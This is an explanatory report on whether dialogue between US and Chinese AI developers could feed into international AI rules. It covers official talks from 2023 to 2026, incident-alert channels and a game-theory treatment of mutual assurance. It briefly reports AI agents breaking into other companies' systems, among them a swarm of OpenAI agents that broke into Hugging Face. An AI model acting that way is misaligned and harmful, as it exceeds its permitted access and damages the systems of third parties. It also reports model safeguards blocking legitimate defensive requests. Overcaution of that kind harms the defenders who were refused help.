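# Dialogue between US and Chinese AI companies as a channel for global AI governance

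## What is company-to-company dialogue, and what other talks surround it?

Company-to-company dialogue is direct exchange between AI developers in different countries, organised by the companies or their associations rather than by governments. Between the United States and China, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would meet firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to compare safety tests, agree on shared standards, make matching promises or warn one another of serious incidents. These companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their governments are rivals, and three years of official contact on AI have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and the outline of an alert channel. These facts explain the interest in whether the companies could build some of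 the common understanding that international rules need.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, like the meeting of US and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks are between private individuals, usually scholars and retired officials, who can speak freely because nothing they say is binding. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such talks on AI and national security since 2019. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private individuals. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was formally a government event, but it had a similar mix, with American and Chinese officials attending alongside academics and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent.

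Strictly speaking, company-to-company dialogue is a kind of Track 2, since company staff are private individuals. It deserves its own name because participants can directly change what their companies do. If the head of a developer's testing team is persuaded that models need a certain test, they can start running it, whereas a scholar can write a paper or brief a minister. But company staff also have to protect trade secrets while talking to competitors, and a Chinese firm may be less independent of its government than an American one. Clear examples are scarce, though private meetings in Geneva in 2023 between staff of American AI companies and Chinese experts come close.

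### The two AI sectors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American developers, and Meta and Microsoft also compete. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) placed China slightly behind the United States in the most advanced AI.

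How far Chinese AI companies trail American ones depends on the measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The figure comes from Arena, a ranking built on users' votes between pairs of answers. Such votes are weak evidence of how models handle long or difficult tasks, and the figure predates Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company gave it only a limited release in the spring of 2026. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some heads of Chinese labs doubted they would ever catch up. They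 complain mainly about computing power, but also about money. The same newspaper put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion, against about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies with listed shares. The fairest description is probably that Chinese models are months behind, and that a much wider gap in chips and capital underlies this.

The sectors also release their models differently. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. They are also cheap. Global Times quoted a price per million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) of $3.96 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

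This difference matters for any safety talks, because the developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, change its safeguards or withdraw it, while the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, called Chinese open models riskier and cited an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models. But closed models also have drawbacks. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The platform's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that American models had been no help in the defence because their safeguards blocked his team's requests, and that the team had turned to an open Chinese model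 (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). American and Chinese developers would thus bring different ideas of a safe release to a meeting, and each could support theirs with a real case.

### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

President Biden and President Xi opened the official channel in November 2023 in Woodside, California, where the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The presidents authorised a diplomatic effort to begin the next year.

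The government-to-government talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but found that the Chinese side regarded runaway AI as an academic worry and wanted to discuss export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, gave two reasons for the Chinese response. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also said they thought less than the Americans did about artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined threshold at which a model could do any intellectual task a person can. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, therefore seemed remote to them. Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese side's lack of interest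 was genuine.

The make-up of the delegations also explains some of the failure. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team under the National Security Council and the State Department, with senior officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with the science and industry ministries only in support. The Americans had come to discuss AI, while the Chinese wanted to steady relations between the two countries. The talks produced no joint statement or project, though both governments afterwards called them constructive.

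One result followed at Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". This wording does not rule out AI in tasks such as sorting warning data, though people often describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

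After that, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks for a year and a half. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Mythos changed attitudes in both capitals, and AI was on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Trump was vaguer, telling Fox News that they had talked about guardrails but that it was hard to set them up "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI.

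Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but it took four months. On 20 September he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The United States proposed a notification mechanism under which each side would tell the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Greer said that chip export controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to a Reuters report in Fakti.bg's *Besant proposes new mechanism for artificial intelligence between the US and China*. That removed from these talks the subject that had stalled the Geneva talks. Trade and finance officials were also now handling AI. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI, although the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

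Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two countries agreed to set up the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On the morning of the summit, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", although his Treasury secretary was already privately negotiating an alert system.

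Most details of the channel are still missing. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (on what the November talks would cover), a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what negotiators had to settle: a shared definition of a major risk, the incidents a government must report, the deadline for reporting them, and the consequences for a government that stays silent. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as late as 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Earlier direct lines between the two countries give some cause for doubt. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

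Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An agreement that the US described on television and China paraphrased loosely is weaker than the Lima sentence. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by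 the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. In early December, it was still unclear whether the dialogue had met that day.

Companies have been close to these events but have not taken part in the negotiations. Elon Musk of Tesla, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple went to Beijing with Trump in May, and all three sat at the main table at the White House state dinner for Xi in September. The Korea Times' *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026) reported that Chinese executives had travelled to Washington for the same dinner but never received their invitations. The two governments had failed to agree on what reciprocity required. The executives' attendance would have done little for AI safety, because the Chinese firms that expected to come included the carmaker BYD, the battery maker CATL and the electronics company Xiaomi, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Lim and Kok listed the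 lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses of the proposed alert system.

On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Some American developers were also calling for a slowdown that month. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both were speaking to governments, and neither proposal depended on talks with Chinese developers.

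### The expert dialogues

Private experts kept meeting while the official channel opened and closed. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks bring together specialists in security and foreign policy. The Chinese side draws on Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding director, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. That is plausible, but the official delegations still arrived with different agendas after five years of expert talks, which shows the limit of the method. In 2026 Brookings published a report from this work on building a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. Bessent named the same danger in May, though he may have been responding only to Mythos rather than influenced by the talks.

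The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together senior computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These scientists can say with authority which dangers are real, but most of them do not run the companies that would have to observe the red lines.

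Chinese experts have made fairly specific proposals for what the two countries should exchange. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, collected their views around the May summit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter, AI Safety China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrower work: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, agreed terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She said these must be reciprocal, because China would not accept risk assessments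 on terms set by the United States alone.

### What the companies hold

Companies hold nearly everything on those lists. They have the models, including unreleased versions. They design and run many of the tests, so they know which ones a model failed and what they changed before release. Bessent talks of exchanging best practices for testing, but much of that practice belongs to a few firms, and he has said that American companies' cooperation with Washington on safety has all been voluntary. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on what the two countries should discuss next, proposes the duties of developers before they release a system as a topic. Officials would struggle to write such duties well without knowing what developers already do.

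The same holds for incidents. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported cases in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, as the Ukrainian news site LB.ua noted in *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). The developer initially holds the logs that show what an agent did and in what order. Under the alert channel the two governments have outlined, a Chinese developer would hear of a dangerous fault in an American model only after the American developer had noticed and reported it, Washington had judged it a national security threat, and Beijing had decided to pass the warning on.

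## How could talks between companies lead to international rules?

An agreement between OpenAI and DeepSeek would not bind the United States or China, because only governments can make international rules. Dialogue between companies therefore has to influence governments or make progress while governments are slow to act. Developers could settle the terms and evidence that negotiators need, or advise the negotiators directly. They could voluntarily adopt safety practices that regulators later make compulsory. They could also convince one another that the other side is being careful too, which would make restraint less risky for everyone.

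### Shared terms and evidence

Two governments cannot promise to report serious AI incidents until they agree on what a serious incident is. Developers already make similar judgments in their ordinary work when they decide which events to log and which test results should delay a release. If American and Chinese developers compared their answers, they could agree on common definitions and run some of the same tests, so that they could interpret each other's results. Officials could then start from those definitions when they write international rules.

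The two governments lack agreed terms for their official talks. Before the September meeting in New York, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to define basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before the November summit, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The governments also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House announcement that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the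 same summit still said AI.

A proposed channel between the US and Chinese governments already draws on definitions from industry. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western AI developers, separates the three activities in its title. Slides of the same name, from a workshop that NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held on 14 May, define information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Elmgren and Koh used these distinctions to design the intergovernmental channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, but changed "reporting" to "notification" because "reporting" suggested a regulatory duty and their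 channel would be voluntary.

Elmgren and Koh also defined an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A slow decline in a model's performance would not count. It is unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would, since it harmed a company's systems but may not have needed a large-scale response. Developers could help by testing draft definitions against real cases from their logs.

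The two countries have some common ground to start from. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages, and found strong or moderate overlap on several topics. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in September 2026, proposed organising the official dialogue around the categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by independent experts: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. China's own official list of risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

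Companies can share vocabulary more easily than evidence about their models' safety. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to the model. In Washington, that argument can easily sound like a request for American technology, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

Company terms have entered law before, though not always to the company's benefit. In 2020, Chinese officials were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had plans for AI-generated media, and that May its research institute proposed a more neutral term, "deep synthesis". Chinese state media had never used the phrase before, but in January 2022 it appeared in the title of a draft regulation, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*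 (Sheehan, 2024). How it got there is unknown. Tencent's term covered far more than face-swapping, and regulators adopted the broad definition, so the rules also covered AI-generated text and image enhancement. Tencent's proposal may therefore have widened the law.

The main reason to doubt this route is that shared vocabulary has grown for years without producing shared policy. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that joint research and common terms survived the political freeze, but the two governments did not coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI. If a lack of shared terms had been the main obstacle to a treaty, such work should have had more effect by now.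 This objection is weaker for the incident channel, because both governments say they want one but still have not said publicly what it is for.

### Voluntary practice that regulators later adopt

Companies can also act before governments do. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argued for this in January 2025, when the two governments had agreed on almost nothing about AI. The month before, 17 Chinese companies had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. These voluntary promises closely resembled the Seoul Commitments, which mostly Western developers had made in May 2024. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought companies in both countries could provide "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built something permanent.

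Singer did not think voluntary promises could replace regulation, but he thought they could lead to it in stages. First, more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments, ideally at the Paris AI summit that February. They would then publish frontier safety frameworks, in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Once the leading developers in both countries worked in roughly the same way, their shared practices would form an informal international minimum. Governments could later write that minimum into law with less argument, since the companies would already know how to comply.

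Singer pointed to China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the state-guided association behind the Chinese commitments, to show that promises can turn into rules. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups made recommendations and wrote a pledge of industry self-discipline. Singer wrote that these formed the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

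According to Sheehan's history, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, asked AIIA in early 2019 to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with academics and the large platform companies. It drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows each user. In the pledge, companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". The committee also wrote technical requirements for algorithms that recommend news and financial content. By 2020 AIIA was offering an official certification for news recommendation systems. The committee asked companies to submit examples of software that made or detected deepfakes, and began drafting ways to evaluate the detectors.

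In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis as matters for legislation. The CAC published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. Parts of the pledge have clear counterparts in the algorithm regulation. The promise to respect users' choices resembles a right to switch off recommendations and delete the tags that personalise them, and the promise about online culture resembles a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

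The certification is probably better evidence of how this route works than the draft pledge AIIA released for the whole AI industry in May 2019. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) described that pledge as relatively general. A company can sign a general pledge without changing anything, but it has to meet a specific requirement to pass a certification, and the regulator can see whether the requirement is workable before making it law.

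Yet the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the regulator commissioned the work rather than adopting a practice that Chinese companies had developed independently. Sheehan describes the committee more modestly than Singer does, as a place for the CAC to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. Important provisions in the final regulation also came from elsewhere. Protections for the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by algorithms followed a magazine's account of the dangers facing food-delivery riders, which spread across the Chinese internet in September 2020. A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition probably came from the antitrust authority. An AIIA pledge is therefore a useful sign of what Beijing may require, but poor evidence that companies' promises cause regulation.

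For a Chinese rule to become an international one, both governments would also have to adopt roughly the same practice, and the United States has no regulator like the CAC to do it. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Still, something similar may be starting in the United States. Several American developers had voluntarily let a government centre test their models, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a process through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. That process is also voluntary and focuses on the models' hacking ability. According to the Asia Society, some people in politics and industry nevertheless see it as the beginning of a licensing system.

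Regulators would also need a practice worth copying. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but found that implementation was mixed. A law based on the text of those frameworks could require things that no company has shown it can do reliably.

Ideas about AI governance may spread without the companies talking to each other, since Chinese policymakers evidently read what Americans publish and borrow from it. Some wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer concluded that Seoul had directly inspired them. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. Dialogue would add more on what the published documents leave out, such as how a company runs a test or which safeguards failed when it tried them.

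### Expert advice in official talks

Governments might reach agreement faster if people who build and test the models advised them. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have little say over decisions, which are made by officials who lack the specialists to evaluate one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more people who test frontier models than any other US government body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, is close to the president, but he has a small staff, and his department has traditionally done little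 on AI.

China has a similar problem. Its Foreign Ministry can speak abroad about AI but cannot assess a model or direct the agencies that regulate the industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates algorithms and online content, while the industry ministry handles technical standards. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, connects several respected research institutions but does not test models itself.

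Because the companies have so much of the expertise, the Asia Society wants any agreement between the governments to include a way for developers, and bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, to contribute. American agencies already rely on such an arrangement with Anthropic, whose models government nuclear specialists have tested for weapons risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The specialists and Anthropic together developed software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are learning the method through the Forum.

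The Geneva talks, where the two delegations were mismatched, are the usual example of talks failing because the right experts were missing. The Asia Society blames the channel's collapse on the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran it, so in its view the American side also lacked technical specialists.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that would give such people a place. It would have four functions:

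- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules
- setting procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by representatives appointed by each government, with subgroups for particular subjects. They want the subgroups to include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, and would introduce the structure in phases. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from it that the two countries can keep talking if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both benefit.

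The industry seats would matter most for definitions and for reviews after an incident, and less for urgent calls between governments. Elmgren's earlier design with Koh was mainly for such calls. It connected the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and the CAC, and CAISI was the link to American developers. Speed was one reason to want a new channel, because the existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice.

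Talks between companies could produce material for these subgroups to use. Developers who had already compared their incident records could bring a draft definition and a list of disagreements, which would be more useful to officials than a general offer of help. Officials could also consult developers in simpler ways. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that Washington invite public comments and ask which industry practices both governments could endorse.

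Unofficial talks already bring companies together with people who have access to government. In October 2025, former officials, scholars and industry figures from both countries met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A year later, Treasury Secretary Bessent presented his plans for the official AI dialogue to the same committee, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). There is no evidence that the earlier talks influenced those plans, but the committee's role in both shows that industry participants can be closely connected to a Treasury secretary.

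But better technical recommendations from experts will not help much if no agency has the power to act on them. The Asia Society similarly points out that the leaders' support for the Geneva talks created a channel but no lasting process. Sending more engineers would have improved the conversation, but it would not have decided who in Washington or Beijing had to follow up.

Company advisers also have a conflict of interest, because someone who helps define a reportable incident is helping decide what their own employer must disclose. Tencent's "deep synthesis" report was well informed, but it also served Tencent's interests. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the technical experts to come from government agencies. That would reduce the conflict of interest but leave out the people with the most recent experience of the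 strongest models. Godek and Elmgren's arrangement is a sensible compromise, with industry in the subgroups and government representatives in charge overall.

### Mutual assurance

A developer might be willing to spend longer on safety if it believed its rivals were doing the same, so dialogue could be useful even if officials adopted nothing from it.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sets out a version of this idea for governments, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would work on safety for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also share warnings of new threats and methods for testing dangerous capabilities, which would help both build AI more safely and give each some idea of what the other was doing. Sheehan expects that, without that knowledge, each country's leaders would assume the other was ignoring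 safety to win.

The exchange would not require trust. An American has no reason to believe a Chinese official who says that China takes a risk "very seriously", but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan therefore seeks confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, though he adds that understanding does not guarantee action. He would also refuse to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he doubts that anyone would do safety work properly as a concession.

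This approach can produce a common position without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander, who support it, see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, each president already favoured the policy for his own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

The same reasoning applies to companies, except that a developer's decision to slow down can depend heavily on what it expects its rivals to do. Sheehan assumes that safety work is worthwhile for each country whatever the other does, but a developer that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff.

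In a simple game, an American and a Chinese developer each choose between careful and rushed work. The table shows what one developer gains, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. The other developer faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer rushes** | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, careful work yields 4*p* on average, and rushed work yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Careful work is better only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than 2/3.

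Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* explains that each player's rational choice depends on what they believe the other will do. A developer gains nothing by rushing if it expects the other to be careful, or by being careful if it expects the other to rush. Both can therefore get stuck rushing even though they would prefer that both were careful.

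Talking helps if it raises a developer's confidence in its rival past the threshold where careful work becomes the better choice. At 60 percent confidence, the developer expects a payoff of 2.4 from careful work and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes. At 70 percent, the payoffs are 2.8 and 2.7, so it works carefully. Raising its confidence from 20 to 50 percent would be a considerable diplomatic success, but the developer would still rush.

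Governments can raise the threshold. Suppose a government punishes its own developer for careful cooperation with a foreign rival, perhaps with an investigation or the loss of a contract, and this lowers the developer's payoff by *g* whatever the rival does. The expected payoff from careful work is now 4*p* − *g*, and the threshold rises to (2 + *g*)/3. With *g* at 0.5, the developer needs to be more than 83 percent sure that its rival will be careful. With *g* at 1, talks between the companies cannot make careful work the better choice, because even if the developer were certain of its rival, careful work would only be as good as rushing.

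Promises raise another difficulty, which the game theorist Robert Aumann identified. A developer benefits from a careful rival whether it plans to be careful itself (it gets 4 instead of 0) or to rush (it gets 3 instead of 2). Either way, it gains by promising care if the promise persuades the rival, so the rival cannot tell from the promise alone what the developer plans to do.

People in laboratory games do not always follow this logic. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's conjecture against the suspicion of the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin that talk would lead to cooperation anyway. Messages helped a great deal when the sender had not yet chosen what to do, but lost most of their effect when the other player knew that the sender had already chosen. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, also found that communication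 moved players towards the better outcome, but that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred a particular choice by the other, as the developers in the table do.

These experiments differ greatly from the situation of companies with billions of dollars at stake, but they suggest that talks should happen early. A promise about testing deserves more weight when the model is still being planned than when the company has already fixed its release date. The experiments also strengthen the case for Sheehan's emphasis on understanding. A company that plans to rush can easily promise to be careful, but it will struggle to discuss the failures of a testing programme it never ran. Even so, a company may run excellent tests and then release the model despite bad results.

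The real market has more than two developers, which makes assurance harder. If a developer has five rivals, and careful work is worth 4 when all five are careful and 0 otherwise, the chance that all five will be careful must still exceed 2/3 for careful work to be the better choice. If the rivals decide independently, the developer must be about 92 percent sure of each one. An American company might be fully convinced that a Chinese competitor will be careful and still rush because it doubts another American company.

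The payoffs may also be wrong. Suppose that rushing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to build a much stronger model takes most of the market. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both companies would be better off if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which talk alone cannot solve but penalties could. If both governments imposed a penalty of 1.5 on rushed work, rushing against a careful rival would be worth 3.5, less than the 4 from careful work, and a developer would choose care once it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would be careful. In that case, assurances between companies can help only after the rules are in place.

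## When have US and Chinese AI companies worked together on safety?

American and Chinese AI companies have rarely dealt with each other directly on safety. Baidu belonged to an American-led association between 2018 and 2020, and in 2024 staff from large companies in both countries worked on security standards for language models. In most other cases, companies from one country met academics or independent experts from the other.

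### Baidu in the Partnership on AI

Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for the technology with academics and civil society groups. On 16 October 2018 the Partnership, which had more than 70 members, announced Baidu, China's leading search company, as its first member from mainland China, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018). Relations between the US and China were already poor, with technology central to their trade war, and CNN (2018) noted that China banned some of Baidu's new partners.

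The Partnership on AI said that Baidu's AI leaders would join its working groups. The three groups at the time covered jobs and the economy; safety-critical AI; and fairness, transparency and accountability. Baidu had a practical interest in safety-critical AI because it ran a large self-driving project called Apollo and had published a safety report on it that July. Its president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said the company wanted to share what it knew and learn from its international peers. There is little public record of what Baidu's staff then contributed.

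The Partnership hoped to add more Chinese members, but Baidu was still the only one when Baidu left. Knight reported in June 2020, in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, that Baidu had cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. According to IndiaAI, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said that Baidu still supported its mission and hoped to return in 2021. There is no sign that Baidu returned.

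Cost alone is a weak explanation for Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* compared an estimated fee of a few hundred thousand dollars with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. At $300,000, the fee would have been about 0.002 percent of revenue. Experts thought the tension between Washington and Beijing mattered more. Both could have contributed, because a company looking for savings starts with whatever benefits it least, and belonging to an American ethics group probably benefited Baidu less in 2020 than in 2018.

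### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In Geneva in July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The meetings were confidential until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024.

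The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that mostly works on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to draw attention to the risks, weaknesses and opportunities of AI models used widely around the world. The participants discussed the dangers of the technology and how to increase investment in safety research. They also went through policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July, and the Bletchley summit, in November.

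The organisers of the private talks briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. When the Financial Times asked about the meetings, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to develop norms and standards for AI on the basis of broad consensus. This fairly warm response suggests that Beijing had no objection to the subject.

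One participant said that international AI safety standards would be impossible unless these actors agreed, and that others would be easier to persuade once they did. But the group lacked the actors it needed, because nobody on the Chinese side could change how Baidu or Tencent tested a model.

The participants planned further meetings on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems respect each society's laws and cultural norms, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). That wording would have let each country keep its own idea of acceptable behaviour, which in China includes political limits on what a model may write. No joint statement from the two meetings or account of a third is public. Almost all public information about the talks comes from one newspaper's conversations with people involved, so it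 is hard to judge whether the talks changed anyone's mind.

### Security standards for language models

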